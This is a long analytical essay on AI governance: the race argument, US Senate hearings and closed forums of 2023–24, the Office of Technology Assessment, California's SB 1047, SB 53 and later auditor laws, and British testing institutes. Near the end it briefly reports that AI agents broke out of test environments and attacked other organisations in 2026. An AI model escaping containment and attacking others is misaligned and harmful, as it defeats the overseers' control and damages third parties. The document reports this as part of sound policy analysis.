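Defenders of the race argument have a better case than most of these submissions suggest. They can accept that leads in AI have been short and still argue that a well-timed one could be decisive. Once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, a country that is six months ahead might pull further away each month. Past chatbot rankings are weak evidence about this because people were doing the research at the time. Abiri describes a related argument by Bostrom, that the leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries spread to everyone. Abiri responds by citing treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but chemical weapons differ from AI in that they don't help their owner design better ones.

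They can also point out that restraint by one side does not remove the danger. In the first row of the table, a careful state facing a reckless rival gets −2 because it loses the race and still risks the accident. They argue that if somebody is going to build the technology, it should be a democracy with a free press, courts and at least some companies that worry about safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called this "the risk of not being first" in autumn 2026.

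The strongest change they could make to the game is to lower the value of losing. Zero is a mild score for living under the permanent dominance of an authoritarian state. If losing instead scores −20, as bad as an accident, and the higher risks from the second row still apply, a careful state with a rushing rival gets −26. It would get −7 by rushing too, so it should rush. But if the rival is careful, being careful still scores better than rushing, by 5 to 4. Each state's best choice is now to copy the other. Two careful states could stay careful, but if each feared that the other would rush, both could rush and face a 60% chance of disaster that neither wanted.

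In that version, knowing what the rival is doing matters more than anything else, and intelligence officials can contribute knowledge that AI researchers lack. The original Manhattan Project illustrates how hard it can be to act on such knowledge. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb in 1939 reasonably feared, given what they knew, that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that the German programme was nowhere near a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, decided he no longer had a reason to be there and left, but almost everyone else stayed until the bomb was finished.

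## Whom the US Senate asked: the hearings and closed forums of 2023 and 2024

Schmidt's commission closed a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 senators began looking for advice themselves. A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held six public hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Chuck Schumer, who led the Democratic majority, thought hearings were the wrong format for the subject and organised nine closed meetings in autumn 2023.

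### The first hearing

Three witnesses testified on 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who had founded AI companies and often criticised the field. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators worried largely about domestic harms, such as cloned voices, imitation songs, lost jobs and the decline of local newspapers. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address.

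Lindsey Graham brought up warfare and gave Altman one minute to answer. Altman called the subject "very far out of my area of expertise", then agreed that AI could let a drone choose its own target and said this shouldn't be allowed. Marcus told senators that he wasn't qualified to choose an international body to oversee AI. The witnesses were often more careful than the senators about the limits of their knowledge. Senators asked a software executive about war and music royalties because he was there to testify.

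John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed tests for dangerous abilities, audits by independent experts, and an agency that would license the most capable systems and could withdraw the licence. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. He also wanted money for safety research and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery preferred rules for particular high-risk uses and saw no need for a new agency. This astonished Graham, who wanted an agency that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress" and thought it would be easy to create.

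Kennedy then asked Altman, the head of an AI company, for names of people who could judge such companies, and whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people, and the room laughed.

### Twenty-one witnesses

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, in which 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony. She recorded each witness's employer and the interest they represented. The table groups the witnesses by the labels in her appendix.

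| Background | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 | Altman (OpenAI), Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), and the heads of three smaller firms, Resemble AI, Reality Defender and Deep Media |
| Research and industry | 3 | Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
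| Other academics | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris |
| News media and their trade associations | 3 | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry at ten of sixteen. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses, so ten would be just under half. The ten also appear to include Marcus and Bengio, two of the best-known critics of how companies were developing AI. But at least 14 of the 21 had held an industry job at some point, including Harris, who is listed as an academic but had worked at Facebook for years.

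The subcommittee heard no testimony from trade unionists, serving federal officials, members of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, or specialists in biological weapons. The first hearing's published record, which runs to nearly 1,500 pages, includes a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, but senators could not question the writer at the hearing.

Leach then read the testimony in passages of about three lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on what the speakers took for granted. She found three shared assumptions: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in the service of American values. She calls the third "AI nationalism", which overlaps with the race argument. Dally, for example, wanted senators to weigh security and misuse against keeping the American lead, while Senator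 Chris Coons worried that Chinese systems would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

She argues that senators took these ideas from industry and often dropped the caveats. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

The order of events weakens this argument. Blumenthal mentioned cancer cures in his opening statement at the first hearing, before any witness spoke, and Leach's example from Senator Dick Durbin also comes from his opening statement. She quotes Dally as saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle and Senator Cory Booker as repeating the metaphor, but Booker used it in May 2023 and Dally did not testify until September. The senators did not get these ideas from these witnesses at these hearings, though they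 may well have picked them up from the companies' publicity.

The method has weaknesses too. Leach coded the testimony alone, reports no check by a second reader, and doesn't count how often each assumption appeared or was challenged. She also set out to find ways industry shapes what people think is possible, so another researcher might have sorted the same passages differently. For instance, she writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power. Yet Altman, whatever his motives, had asked for a licence that an agency could take away, which doesn't fit a story of industry asking to be left alone.

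Her best evidence is Blumenthal's response to calls for a pause. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed it, and both testified at the second hearing. At that hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He may have been right, but whether a pause would happen depended partly on senators, and he spoke as though they had no say in it.

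The companies also have influence outside hearings, where it is less visible. Leach points to their lobbying and research funding. The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024, while OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million.

### Behind closed doors

Schumer planned his meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with one fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. At a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses and often use the time to make speeches. VentureBeat reports that Schumer told an audience in July 2023 that he wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another and try to reach some consensus while senators listened. The four organisers later said they had also wanted experts to challenge each other candidly.

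The first forum took place on 13 September 2023. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counts 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Schmidt, as well as union and civil-rights leaders. About 60% of the guests came from prominent technology companies. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions, and Schumer closed the forum to the press and the public.

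Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, thought the union leaders and academics were there to make a meeting for rich men look better. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* reports that Young responded by asking whom the critics would add, and that Rounds said the guests compete with one another and hold different views.

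Rounds's answer addresses only part of the objection. Rival companies can disagree about licensing and still agree that governments should spend more on AI, as the companies on Schmidt's commission did. But the later guest lists were broader. Fortune (2023) counts 165 guests over the nine forums, and by the seventh forum, 13 of the 127 guests so far had come from unions. The organisers also published the guests' written statements, which let outsiders read the experts' claims but not see what happened when somebody challenged them.

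Fewer senators came as the series went on. On 6 December, apart from the hosts, two senators attended at least part of the eighth forum and five attended at least part of the ninth. This low attendance weakens the case for holding the forums in private, since they were supposed to educate the Senate.

At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell objected to the question itself, saying that people decide what to do about AI rather than forecast it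 like the weather. Both men turned from how likely the harm is to how much risk people should accept, which a probability alone can't determine.

Russell also said that several guests had put the probability at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. The forum left no public transcript to check this against, and Russell was himself a party to the argument. Even if he counted correctly, financial interest need not explain the belief, because people who think AI is harmless are more likely to start or invest in an AI company.

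The organisers put national security in a separate meeting from loss of control. This ninth forum took place the same day with a different guest list. The 21 guests included Schmidt, the heads of the defence companies Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, retired officers and a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Only two civil-liberties groups and one union had representatives there. In opening remarks of about 450 words, Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times, and he put his first questions to Schmidt.

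Miller's account of the discussion comes from people who were there. Industry guests asked the government to spend more, make "big bets on AI" and become a better customer. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of engineers and technical staff, replied that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required strict oversight. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that security agencies used some of the government's most consequential AI with hardly any enforceable safeguards. Both men were badly outnumbered, and neither needed to know how to train a model to make these points.

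### National security in the roadmap

Schumer and his three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024). The report mostly encourages Senate committees to consider, explore or develop legislation. It mentions many bills that other senators had already introduced but, as The Washington Times (2024) reports, proposes none of its own.

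The four senators' most definite request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI as soon as possible. Schmidt's commission had proposed that figure in 2021, and the senators kept it after 150 more experts had given their views. Schmidt and the commission's former director, Ylli Bajraktari, had each attended two of the forums, and the former commissioner José-Marie Griffiths had attended one.

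To reach it, the senators asked for emergency appropriations, a label that lets Congress spend beyond its usual budget limits. This is a small example of what securitization theorists describe, since a claim of urgency would have lifted an ordinary rule. The senators also wanted the emergency money to cover defence, including work on autonomous weapons platforms and tests of whether models could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

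The roadmap is more tentative about misuse and loss of control. It encourages companies to test their systems and withhold any that fall short of industry standards. It calls on committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release, to define artificial general intelligence, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it is.

The senators asked for a framework to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They suggested as a model the Atomic Energy Act's treatment of restricted data, which dates to 1946. Applied to AI, this approach could let officials make a company's own product secret, and few people outside the government and the company could then check whether the secrecy was justified.

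### What became law

By October 2026, Congress had not enacted any of Altman's three proposals, nor the safety review or recall powers that Marcus wanted, even though several senators had supported a regulator at the first hearing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch backed a federal AI agency there. They did not settle what the agency would license or at what point a system would count as dangerous.

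Some narrower measures became law. The roadmap had supported legislation against intimate images published without the subject's consent, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, which partly meets the roadmap's request for a closer look at artificial general intelligence. The first measure protected identifiable victims, and the second was part of a bill that Congress passes every year. A licensing agency had neither advantage, and the companies it would regulate disagreed about whether they wanted it.

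### Congress's own advisers

The Senate once had its own technical advisers. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees requested most of its studies. For each study, a small staff recruited an advisory panel of specialists and people with a stake in the outcome, sent drafts to outside reviewers, and set out several policy options with their likely consequences. The office generally did not recommend an option, which kept its factual analysis separate from the policy choice that belonged to elected members.

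A 1984 paper shows what the office could do on national security. President Reagan had proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, and the office commissioned a study from the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that the country should not base its policy on one. Defence officials asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had other experts review it and decided not to withdraw it.

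The office had trouble deciding how independent to be from Congress. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to lead federal technology policy and drew up his own list of priorities. But members of Congress wanted it to work for them, and his successor paid closer attention to the committees.

Republicans won both houses in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and in 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, saving about $20 million a year. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee as arguing that the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members, could probably take over many of the office's duties. Critics also complained that the office's studies arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and some conservatives still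 resented its work on missile defence.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has since taken on part of the work. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 GAO technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year, whereas the old office produced around 750 reports and papers in 23 years. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology team, with plans to grow it from 49 analysts to 140. The team can explain a technology and examine how agencies use it, but judging a frontier model requires access that the company that built it controls.

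Members also rely on their own staff and on committee staff, who are usually generalists. Fellowships bring in scientists and engineers for a year or so, often at no cost to the host office, so it matters who funds them. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose major causes included catastrophic AI risk, was funding a programme that placed fellows in Congress, and that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group through a scientific association. The fellows may have given excellent advice, but a senator looking for an adviser with no connection to the companies or their critics had few people to ask.

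### Questioning people who know more

Legislators vote on medicines, banks and dams without being doctors, bankers or engineers. Defenders of this arrangement say that legislators' job is to decide what risks the public should bear, and that they only need to question experts well to get the facts. In *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) agree that most policymakers can't judge an AI system themselves and must depend on experts, but think policymakers do better with some general understanding of existing rules and standards.

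The first hearing partly supports this view. Graham needed only a few questions to establish that IBM opposed the agency OpenAI wanted. Klobuchar's office found a serious fault in ChatGPT by asking it about a polling place. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. He was under oath and in public, so reporters could check the claim later. Several senators also sent written questions afterwards, which gave their staff time to prepare better ones.

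The objection is that somebody who can't judge the subject can't judge the experts either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took this up in a 2001 paper, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?". He thought a layperson could still look at how well each expert answers the other, what other specialists think, and each expert's credentials, track record and any interest in the outcome.

Most of these clues are weak when applied to AI. A fluent speaker can win an exchange while being wrong. The eighth forum included both Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's best-known AI research team. They disagree sharply about catastrophic risk, so comparing their credentials won't show who is right. Interests are hard to interpret too. When Altman asked for a licensing agency, he might have been putting safety ahead of profit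 or hoping for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

Track records are a more promising way to judge witnesses, at least on AI capabilities. Many witnesses made claims in 2023 about what the models would soon be able to do, and by 2026 anybody could compare those claims with what happened. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and a good forecaster of capabilities might still be wrong about danger. But a good forecasting record would give a senator better grounds for listening than a job title or a confident manner. A permanent technical staff could keep such records and tell members which witnesses to call back, which a senator with a few minutes for questions can't do alone.

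## California's SB 1047: when the experts disagreed

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for trying to prevent a catastrophe, a kind of law that Congress had discussed but not passed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Famous AI researchers took opposite sides, so legislators could not settle the matter by deferring to the experts.

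### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and over $100 million in computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Few if any models on the market had reached the 10^26 threshold. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

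The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so the bill covered loss of control as well as misuse. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

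Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before release, it would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it internally, except for training and testing. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish the audit with sensitive parts removed, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

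The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

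The developer would have judged first whether its model was too dangerous. If the attorney general sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its precautions with those of similar companies. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on auditing and on which models to cover. Its nine seats included places for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, a condition that Schmidt and several of his fellow commissioners could not have met.

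### The two coalitions

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In August 2024 the three of them and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed a letter describing the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) had opened with a warning from current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the technology's risks, including loss of control.

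Yann LeCun opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with him, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in neural networks, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open models. Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

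All these people had contributory expertise in AI, but many also had something to gain or lose. LeCun worked for Meta, which published open models. Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in AI start-ups and campaigned hard against the bill. Ng ran a fund for AI start-ups. On the other side, Dan Hendrycks held a stake in a company that sold AI safety tools while the lobbying arm of his Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. He gave up the stake after critics drew attention to it.

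The companies were split as well. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic had first asked for changes and got several of them. The state senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. In late August the bill still passed comfortably, by 48–16 in the assembly and 30–9 in the senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

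Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". These members of Congress and the state legislators both had a democratic mandate, from many of the same voters.

### National security as a reason to leave AI to Washington

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because of AI's importance for national security and competitiveness. Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license such models. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI really wanted federal rules, though by August it was fairly clear that Congress would not pass any soon.

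Wiener replied that he would also prefer Congress to act, but it had not, and he doubted that it would. If California had to leave such matters to Congress, he said, it should never have passed its data privacy law. He noted that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any particular provision, and he cited two former defence officials who supported the bill, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Wiener had also called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

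Securitization theory mostly describes speakers who invoke security to gain exceptional powers, but OpenAI invoked it to keep California from using its ordinary power to legislate. Both sides named similar dangers, but treating those dangers as matters of national security can make a state legislature look like the wrong body to deal with them.

This argument has some merit, since federal agencies know things about foreign spies and weapons programmes that California officials do not, and fifty different state laws would be a burden. But states already regulate chemical plants and hospitals, which matter to national security too. The bill's drafters also accommodated federal authority. State guidance had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, developers' duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and federal law would override the bill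 if Congress passed one.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The experts disagreed about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun thought existing systems were far too limited to justify such fears, while Hinton and Bengio thought the danger could be only years away. Evidence can eventually narrow this disagreement, but in 2024 nobody had a test that would have convinced both sides.

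They also disagreed about what the bill would do to open models, which anyone can download and change. This dispute was largely about what the text required. Li worried that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. But the final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, so a copy on someone else's computer could have kept running.

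Her side's worry about liability was better founded. A developer could be responsible for harms that its model "materially enabled", even if somebody else had modified the model first. Oddly, the bill's definition of a modified copy, read literally, left out models that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, the kind of tampering people feared most. But developers still had to plan for later modifications, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models. Because the bill was vetoed, we don't know whether any would have.

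Other disagreements were about values. Li and Ng gave more weight to the harm the bill would probably soon do to students and small companies, while its supporters gave more weight to an unlikely but irreversible disaster. They also disagreed about who should be held responsible for misuse. Few people would blame a motor manufacturer for a guided bomb, but governments do regulate explosives before anyone misuses them. How closely a frontier model resembles explosives is partly a technical question, but how much research to give up for safety is a value judgment.

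### The governor's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications. He said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He gave three main reasons for the veto.

He argued first that a rule based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He had a point about the drafting. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million minimum was fixed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the rule to cheaper models. Still, if a rule misses some dangerous models, that is usually a reason to widen it.

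Governor Newsom's second reason for vetoing the bill was that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those are good criteria for software that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment. They work less well for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that ability is dangerous even if the company sells the model as a writing assistant.

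Newsom also wanted rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. This is the most reasonable of his objections, since the evidence was thin. But he did not say what evidence would be enough, and the bill would have produced some by making companies test their models and record the results. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, replied that it mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the bill, which would also have banned some releases and allowed heavy penalties.

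### The governor's own experts

Newsom then commissioned the analysis he had found missing. Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group took advice from well beyond Li's side of the debate, though her selection had looked like a sign of what Newsom wanted to hear. The reviewers listed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) include Bengio and Lessig, who had both asked Newsom to sign the bill.

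The group published a draft in March 2025. *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (Ramirez, 2025) reports that the group asked lawmakers to make companies disclose risks, set up independent evaluation of models and protect whistleblowers. It also asked them to consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government.

The final report, published on 17 June, was more alarmed than one might have expected from a group with Li among its leaders. It warned of "potentially irreversible harms", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, and noted how much the models had improved since the veto. Anthropic had said that its newest models might help would-be terrorists make biological weapons, and an OpenAI model had reportedly outscored 94% of virologists on an important test. Both made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction,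 although the test result shows only what a model knows, not whether a beginner could use it to make a virus.

The group agreed with Newsom on thresholds. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, reports that it wanted lawmakers to consider tested risks and a model's wider effects as well as its size. It also stressed outside evaluation, because developers do not always volunteer information about how they build and test their models. One of the group's leaders was a prominent opponent of the bill, yet the group endorsed weaker forms of several of the bill's requirements. That narrowed the disagreement about facts, but the group did not recommend the hardest choice in SB 1047, a ban on releasing dangerous models.

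### What the legislature took from them

Wiener used the report in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a disclosure law that also protects whistleblowers.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Working group, 2025 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Look at tested risks and wider effects as well as size | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
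| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Not proposed | No |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit | Recommended | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not proposed | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Consider a reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | Not specified | $1 million per violation |

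The legislature adopted the group's ideas on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but left out mandatory evaluation. It also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom signed the bill, although he had called a size threshold misleading when he vetoed SB 1047. The revenue test addresses the concern about start-ups, but not the risk from small dangerous models.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 as they considered it. In July 2025 its whistleblower protection covered contractors as well as employees, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) mentions only employees in its September analysis.

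SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Outsiders can read and criticise the company's reasoning, which gives the public more information than it had before, and the state can fine the company for breaking its own rules. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the law gives no one outside it the power to overrule that judgement.

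The law also leaves out some serious events because companies must report only incidents that meet a high bar, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. After AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations in 2026, Newsom asked for recommendations on extending the reporting duty to such incidents. SB 1047 might have covered some of them, because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

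### Who audits the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluation, which SB 53 lacked. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying the industry could not "grade its own homework".

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, presents the bill as putting a main recommendation of the governor's panel into law. This is only partly true, because the bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

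Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before they can sell audits of a company's compliance with state AI laws. To register, they supply contact details, any certifications, and descriptions of their services and methods. They don't have to pass an examination, and the state says expressly that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 sets rules for auditors' independence, but they have gaps. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, and nobody may audit work they were responsible for at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), drops that restriction. The auditor must give its report to the company, but nobody has to publish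 it. Under SB 1047, the public would have seen a redacted version, and the attorney general could have demanded the full report.

Under SB 813, the audited company can pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Banks paid credit-rating agencies on similar terms before 2008, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. An auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient even without a bonus for a favorable result. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

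So far these laws have taken little judgement away from lawmakers, because no company has to get an audit. They are most likely to matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury that can't assess a model itself may rely heavily on the audit, so a private auditor's opinion could influence whether a victim wins compensation.

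The auditors may also end up deciding what counts as safe, because each one proposes the tests and measures it will use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission and only requires the agency to consult existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It doesn't specify who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

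Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a clearer division of labour in 2019, which they called "regulatory markets" for AI. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and every company must hire one. California had created the private experts but had not set public targets or required companies to use the experts.

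Newsom moved to fill those gaps within days. On 18 September he signed an order that brought the criteria for verification organisations forward to May 2027 and the register to December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked for advice on an emergency shutdown requirement, an idea that CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) traces to the bill he had vetoed.

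Hadfield advised on the answer with three other experts, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Their strengths were more in law, social science and government than in building models, so they were better suited to judge who should hold which power than how a shutdown would work. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) published the recommendations on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would ease the pressure Saurous described.

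Anthropic welcomed parts of the report in a statement from Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead the 2025 working group. His move to Anthropic doesn't discredit the working group's report, but the final text of AB 1405 would let an auditor make the same move as soon as an audit ended.

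## From "safety" to "security": the British and American testing institutes

California left the testing of models to private auditors, whom companies don't have to hire. Since 2023, Britain and the United States had instead been hiring people who could test frontier models for the government. Both governments at first called this work "safety", but dropped the word in 2025.

### Britain hires its own testers

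The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million to spend, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth had studied machine learning at Cambridge, founded a concert-listings company and then invested in AI start-ups. That spring he had written a long newspaper essay asking companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". As a condition of the role, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large models. That condition was public, whereas Schmidt's financial disclosure form stayed secret.

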